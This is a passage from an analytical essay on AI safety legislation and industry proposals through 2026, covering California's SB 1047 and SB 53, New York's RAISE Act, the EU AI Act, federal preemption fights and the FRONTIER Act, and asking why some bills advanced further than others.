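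Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter on 12 September. He wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

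His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that somebody independent can check their safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

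Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised to match it and said companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had already said in July that the world might have to pace AI development. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei.

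The two governments that matter most did not support the proposed slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Others distrusted Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A leading company does stand to gain if everyone slows down. But an embedded evaluator can also embarrass that company, so the first step is at least a promise that outsiders can check.

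In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on self-improving AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

The day after it appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed most of these measures and estimated the delay they would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays, assuming that companies maintain the waiting periods as progress accelerates.

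| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic had also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimated that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The estimate comes from the group's own model and is highly uncertain, but it shows why advocates of a halt were not satisfied.

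Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insists on racing, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it can without losing. His position is much closer to Irving's conditional pause than to an unconditional halt. Amodei now accepts that the industry should slow down, but he and Lifland still disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the American lead might be long enough to allow that delay. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, which is longer than the United States can delay without an agreement with China.

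## What happened to the bills

The laws that governments have passed on catastrophic risk require much less of developers than a halt, or even the speed limit Amodei proposed. Most require the largest companies to publish their plans for handling dangerous models and to report serious accidents. In the United States, the states have passed nearly all of these laws. According to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues cite, states had enacted one law on AI by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, almost none of them about catastrophe. Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models, and its longest fight has been over whether to override state laws.

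### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, then a state senator for San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI had proposed no measures.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

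Hinton, Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose own company was building advanced models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

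Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She was applying the distraction claim to a particular bill. She also feared the bill would harm innovation and freely available models, so it's hard to tell how much the distraction claim mattered to her.

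Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He gave two main reasons. He said a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards even to basic functions. Newsom said he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to help design a better law.

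### SB 53, a year later

Three scholars led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that the state collect reports of accidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It did not endorse any particular bill.

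Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added duties based on the report. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
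| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None (Wiener removed a requirement that would have started in 2030) |
| Accident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
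| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step |

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 don't explain very well why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is used. If he had mainly worried about small models and risky settings, he should have disliked both bills. The remaining differences are SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, audits, shutdown requirement and larger penalties, all of which would have cost developers more.

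Companies also had less reason to resist in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them had promised governments to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 made much of that promise a legal duty. The working group helped too, because Newsom could say he was following experts, including one who had opposed the earlier bill. When he signed the law, he presented it as a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow, at a time when Congress had not acted.

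A company can comply with the narrower law by publishing a document that covers every required heading but reveals very little. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, points out this weakness in *Congress Should Do Something* and gives the example of Musk's company xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

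### New York, Illinois and auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with Alex Bores as its lead sponsor in the Assembly. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology investors and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it.

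New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign the bill on condition that the legislature replace much of its text with California's wording. The changes removed the ban on releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force when Bores lost his race for Congress.

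Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026, imposes much the same duties as California's law and adds the independent audits that California had dropped. Bullock thinks the provisions are well designed but doubts they will work. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. The act requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but gives no agency explicit power to write those standards. Illinois also has far less capacity than the federal government to supervise technology companies based in other states.

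California took up auditing again the same year with two laws. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private organisations to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers whose models passed. AB 1405 began as a register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Such a register could be useful to both camps, because one auditor might test a hiring system for discrimination while another tested a model's knowledge of pathogens. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants private verifiers to compete for this kind of work, promoted SB 813 and later praised a federal bill that contained the same idea.

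### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for systems that sort job applicants or assess asylum claims. It set no separate duties for models with thousands of possible uses. National ministers agreed to cover such general-purpose systems in December 2022. They had negotiated most of that text before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent but can't have put it on the agenda. The Parliament added its own duties for foundation models in June 2023, as its twelve negotiators had promised after the pause letter.

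The most serious opposition to binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act came late, and from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy rejected such rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied hard. Negotiators reached a compromise the following month.

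Under that compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report accidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that California later adopted. These duties applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Most leading companies signed a code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

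Both camps got something from the act, but their issues also competed for time in the final negotiations. Negotiators spent most of a 22-hour session on general-purpose models before turning to police use of facial recognition. Governments won exceptions there that digital-rights groups disliked, though they had wanted those exceptions all along and might well have won them even if the issue had come up earlier.

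### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a huge budget bill. Republicans used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States could use a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) noted that this would probably have put the money at risk for Cruz's own state, Texas, because its Republican governor had just signed a broad AI law.

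David Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies wanted the ban. Its opponents had little in common except that each wanted to keep some state law or the chance to pass one.

| Opponents of the ban | What they feared |
|---|---|
| Children's groups and bereaved parents | Losing state rules on chatbots and social media |
| Musicians, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee | Losing Tennessee's law against AI imitations of artists' voices |
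| Civil-rights groups and unions | Unfair automated decisions about jobs, housing and benefits |
| Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors | Losing powers that belong to the states |
| Populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon | The power of large technology companies |
| Catastrophic-risk groups and Dario Amodei | A decade with no rules on advanced models from any government |

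On 29 June Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. Children's groups and others told her the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew from the deal the next day. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then moved to delete the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to delete his own proposal once he had lost. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, attributes the result to how the drafters wrote it to satisfy the reconciliation rules. In September Cruz included the idea again in a new framework, and Trump's science adviser told him that overriding state laws was "something to look at closely", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

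Still, about half a dozen groups with different fears had defeated something the industry and a powerful committee chairman both wanted. They didn't need to agree on which harm was worst, because no group could save its own law without saving the others' too.

### Overriding state laws without Congress

Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025, and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*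 (2026), but lawsuits and lost funding can make it expensive for a state to keep one.

The administration also put pressure on Republican allies in the states, including Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The pressure worked in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, would have required safety plans, accident reports and whistleblower protection from developers of the largest models, and child-protection plans for popular chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, according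 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The primary involved many local issues, so the result doesn't show what voters thought about AI, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't prevent Fiefia from winning.

Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems was the most ambitious that the present-harms camp had won in any state. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but Polis had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once.

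The pressure failed elsewhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. By the end of November, neither this theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

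The industry argues for a single national law mainly on cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company therefore has to watch many proposals, although about seven in eight fail.

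In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, a law firm's analysis, took the 99–1 vote as the best evidence that Congress would find this hard, and saw more agreement on narrower subjects such as children and deepfakes. That same month Blackburn published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override conflicting state laws while adding federal rules on children's safety and copyright. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes her as aiming to solve "the patchwork of state laws". Nine months earlier she had led the vote against Cruz's ban. Her two positions are consistent if she had objected to giving up Tennessee's law without getting anything in return.

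### The bargain that split the advocates

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House offered more federal regulation in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 ban and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to regular audits. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

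Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good. He admired its auditing provisions, under which a federal agency would license auditors, set minimum standards and write rules on conflicts of interest, all of which Illinois lacked. But the phrase "specifically regulating" worried him. No existing federal law that overrides state laws uses it, so no court has said what it means. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock thought most safety advocates would accept federal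 rules on catastrophic risk that replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk.

Most advocates disliked the draft, for different reasons. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps run Public First, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against the draft in Trahan's own state. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court against other state measures. The Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of the industry, published polls in which 63 per cent of Trahan's constituents and 56 per cent of Obernolte's opposed the plan. The question, as quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, was about "efforts to weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk, wording likely to increase opposition. Companies objected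 to the auditing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks rewriting the draft and introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would block new state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and accident reports. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce order a developer to withhold or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. According to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), ignoring such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

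This emergency power would have replaced the government's improvised use of export controls. On 12 June the government had used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone, with no hearing and on doubtful legal authority. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through the new procedure.

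The rewrite divided groups that had been on the same side in 2025. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". In *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, described it as a step in the right direction that still had important problems. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill because the narrower clause met its main objection.

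Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still wanted changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he pointed out that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to build. The sponsors had also removed the three-year limit, so states would lose these powers permanently. Developers would still decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release, unless the government stepped in. The sponsors had also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that an employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel but might lose their job for doing so.

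The split did not follow the division between the two camps. Public Knowledge, which works mainly on consumers' rights, supported the bill, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has received money from the catastrophic-risk camp's largest funder, withheld its support. They disagreed about how much state power was worth giving up for a federal audit, and about whether Congress would ever improve a weak law after passing it. The second question matters a great deal because states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has.

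Trade groups responded cautiously. TechNet, which represents technology companies, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it. House leaders sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by September.

### After the midterms

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to continue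 without him.

A federal floor removes most of what the industry wanted from the bargain, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state law as well as the federal one. Somebody would also have to decide which law was "more protective". The industry therefore has less reason to support the bill, and advocates have more.

Even with the new majorities, a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, with all members voting, 31 House Republicans. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, disagreed about overriding state laws, but none expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia said he would bring his Utah bill back first.

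Committee chairs may also slow legislation down. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Semafor, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. The same members also have other proposals to consider. In July Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to suspend them. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, included the same requirement. In November Moran and two Democrats started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members.

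### The White House accord

Between the FRONTIER Act's introduction and the election, the administration produced an alternative that did not require a vote. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. No court can enforce it, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

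The accord did not reach any rung of the ladder, even though it followed the break-ins, Amodei's call for a slowdown and months of bad publicity. Biden had responded similarly to the warnings of 2023, getting voluntary promises from seven companies that July. Both presidents could announce a response within weeks.

Its promise of outside auditors goes further than SB 53 requires. But it lets each company choose its own auditor, and the reports mention no minimum standards. Bullock makes the same complaint about Illinois, and this promise, unlike the Illinois requirement, has no law behind it. A company that already pays for such audits might now object less to a legal requirement, since its rivals would have to pay too. It could equally tell Congress that the problem has been dealt with.

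### Testing the claim about division

All the bills above reached the formal agenda, so they can't show whether disputes between the camps keep other AI regulation off it, as people who want the camps to cooperate often argue. They can still help test a weaker claim, that these disputes explain why some bills advanced further than others.

How united advocates were doesn't explain much about what happened to the bills. Advocates were fairly united behind SB 1047, and it failed. They were badly split over the federal draft of June 2026, and within seven weeks its sponsors had written a bill that more of them liked. The dispute worked as a form of bargaining, although it may also have used up time that the sponsors needed before the election. The Senate vote of July 2025 shows that groups can win together without settling their differences, but blocking a measure is easier than passing a law,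 because it doesn't require them to agree on a text.

A bill's content explains more of the outcome. California's two bills had the same author, the same governor, the same party in control and many of the same supporters, which makes the comparison unusually close. The version without a ban on unsafe releases became law. New York's governor removed the same ban from her state's bill before signing it. But company opposition changed along with the content, so neither case shows whether the governors objected to the ban itself or only to the political fight it would have caused.

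Company opposition alone is a poor predictor of whether a bill will fail. Technology companies got their way over SB 1047 and mostly over RAISE, but they lost in Connecticut and failed to get the federal ban on state AI laws, which they wanted most. Their influence seems greatest over the details of a bill and in private talks with a governor, and it was weakest when 100 senators had to vote in public on whether states could protect children.

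Party control can't explain the difference between California's two bills, since Democrats ran the state throughout. Republicans held both chambers of Congress in 2025, but Trump still didn't get his national law. Utah is the clearest case for party politics, but loyalty to the president mattered more there than which party had the votes. A Republican White House stopped a Republican's bill in a state that Republicans run.

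Events help explain the timing of AI legislation and who sponsors it. ChatGPT made Europe's negotiators pay more attention to general-purpose models, and Trahan credits Mythos for her decision to join Obernolte. The attack on Hugging Face may have improved the FRONTIER Act's reception, but it can't have inspired the bill. The sponsors had been revising the text since June, and they introduced it only days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without any comparable event.

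Division among advocates may matter more before a bill is introduced, when its effects are harder to see. The Center for AI Policy never found a sponsor in Congress for its licensing bill, and it closed after funders who shared its fears declined to keep it open. Their disagreement with the center over tactics is one plausible reason. Britain's promised bill on advanced models has not appeared either, but nothing suggests that disputes among advocates delayed it.

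The table compares the cases in which the main supporters and opponents are clearest.

| Measure | Main framing | Supporters | Opponents | Split among advocates | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophe | Center for AI Safety, Encode, Hinton, Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, leading Democrats in Congress | Small; some critics preferred a focus on present harms | Passed both chambers, vetoed 2024 |
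| SB 53, California | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Encode, Anthropic | Some investors and trade groups | Small | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophe, then transparency | Bores, safety groups | Investors and trade groups | Small | Signed 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| General-purpose rules, EU AI Act | Systemic risk, copyright | Parliament, Future of Life Institute | Mistral, Aleph Alpha; France, Germany and Italy until the compromise | Some competition with surveillance issues | In force for new models since August 2025 |
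| Ban on state AI laws, US Congress | Innovation, rivalry with China | Cruz, Sacks, large technology companies | Children's groups, artists, unions, states, safety groups | None that mattered | Passed the House, removed by the Senate 99–1 in 2025 |
| HB 286, Utah | Catastrophe and child safety | Fiefia | White House | None evident | Died in the state Senate, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Catastrophe, national security | Encode, Public Knowledge | Americans for Responsible Innovation, unless amended | Large, over state powers | In committee; Trahan rewriting it |
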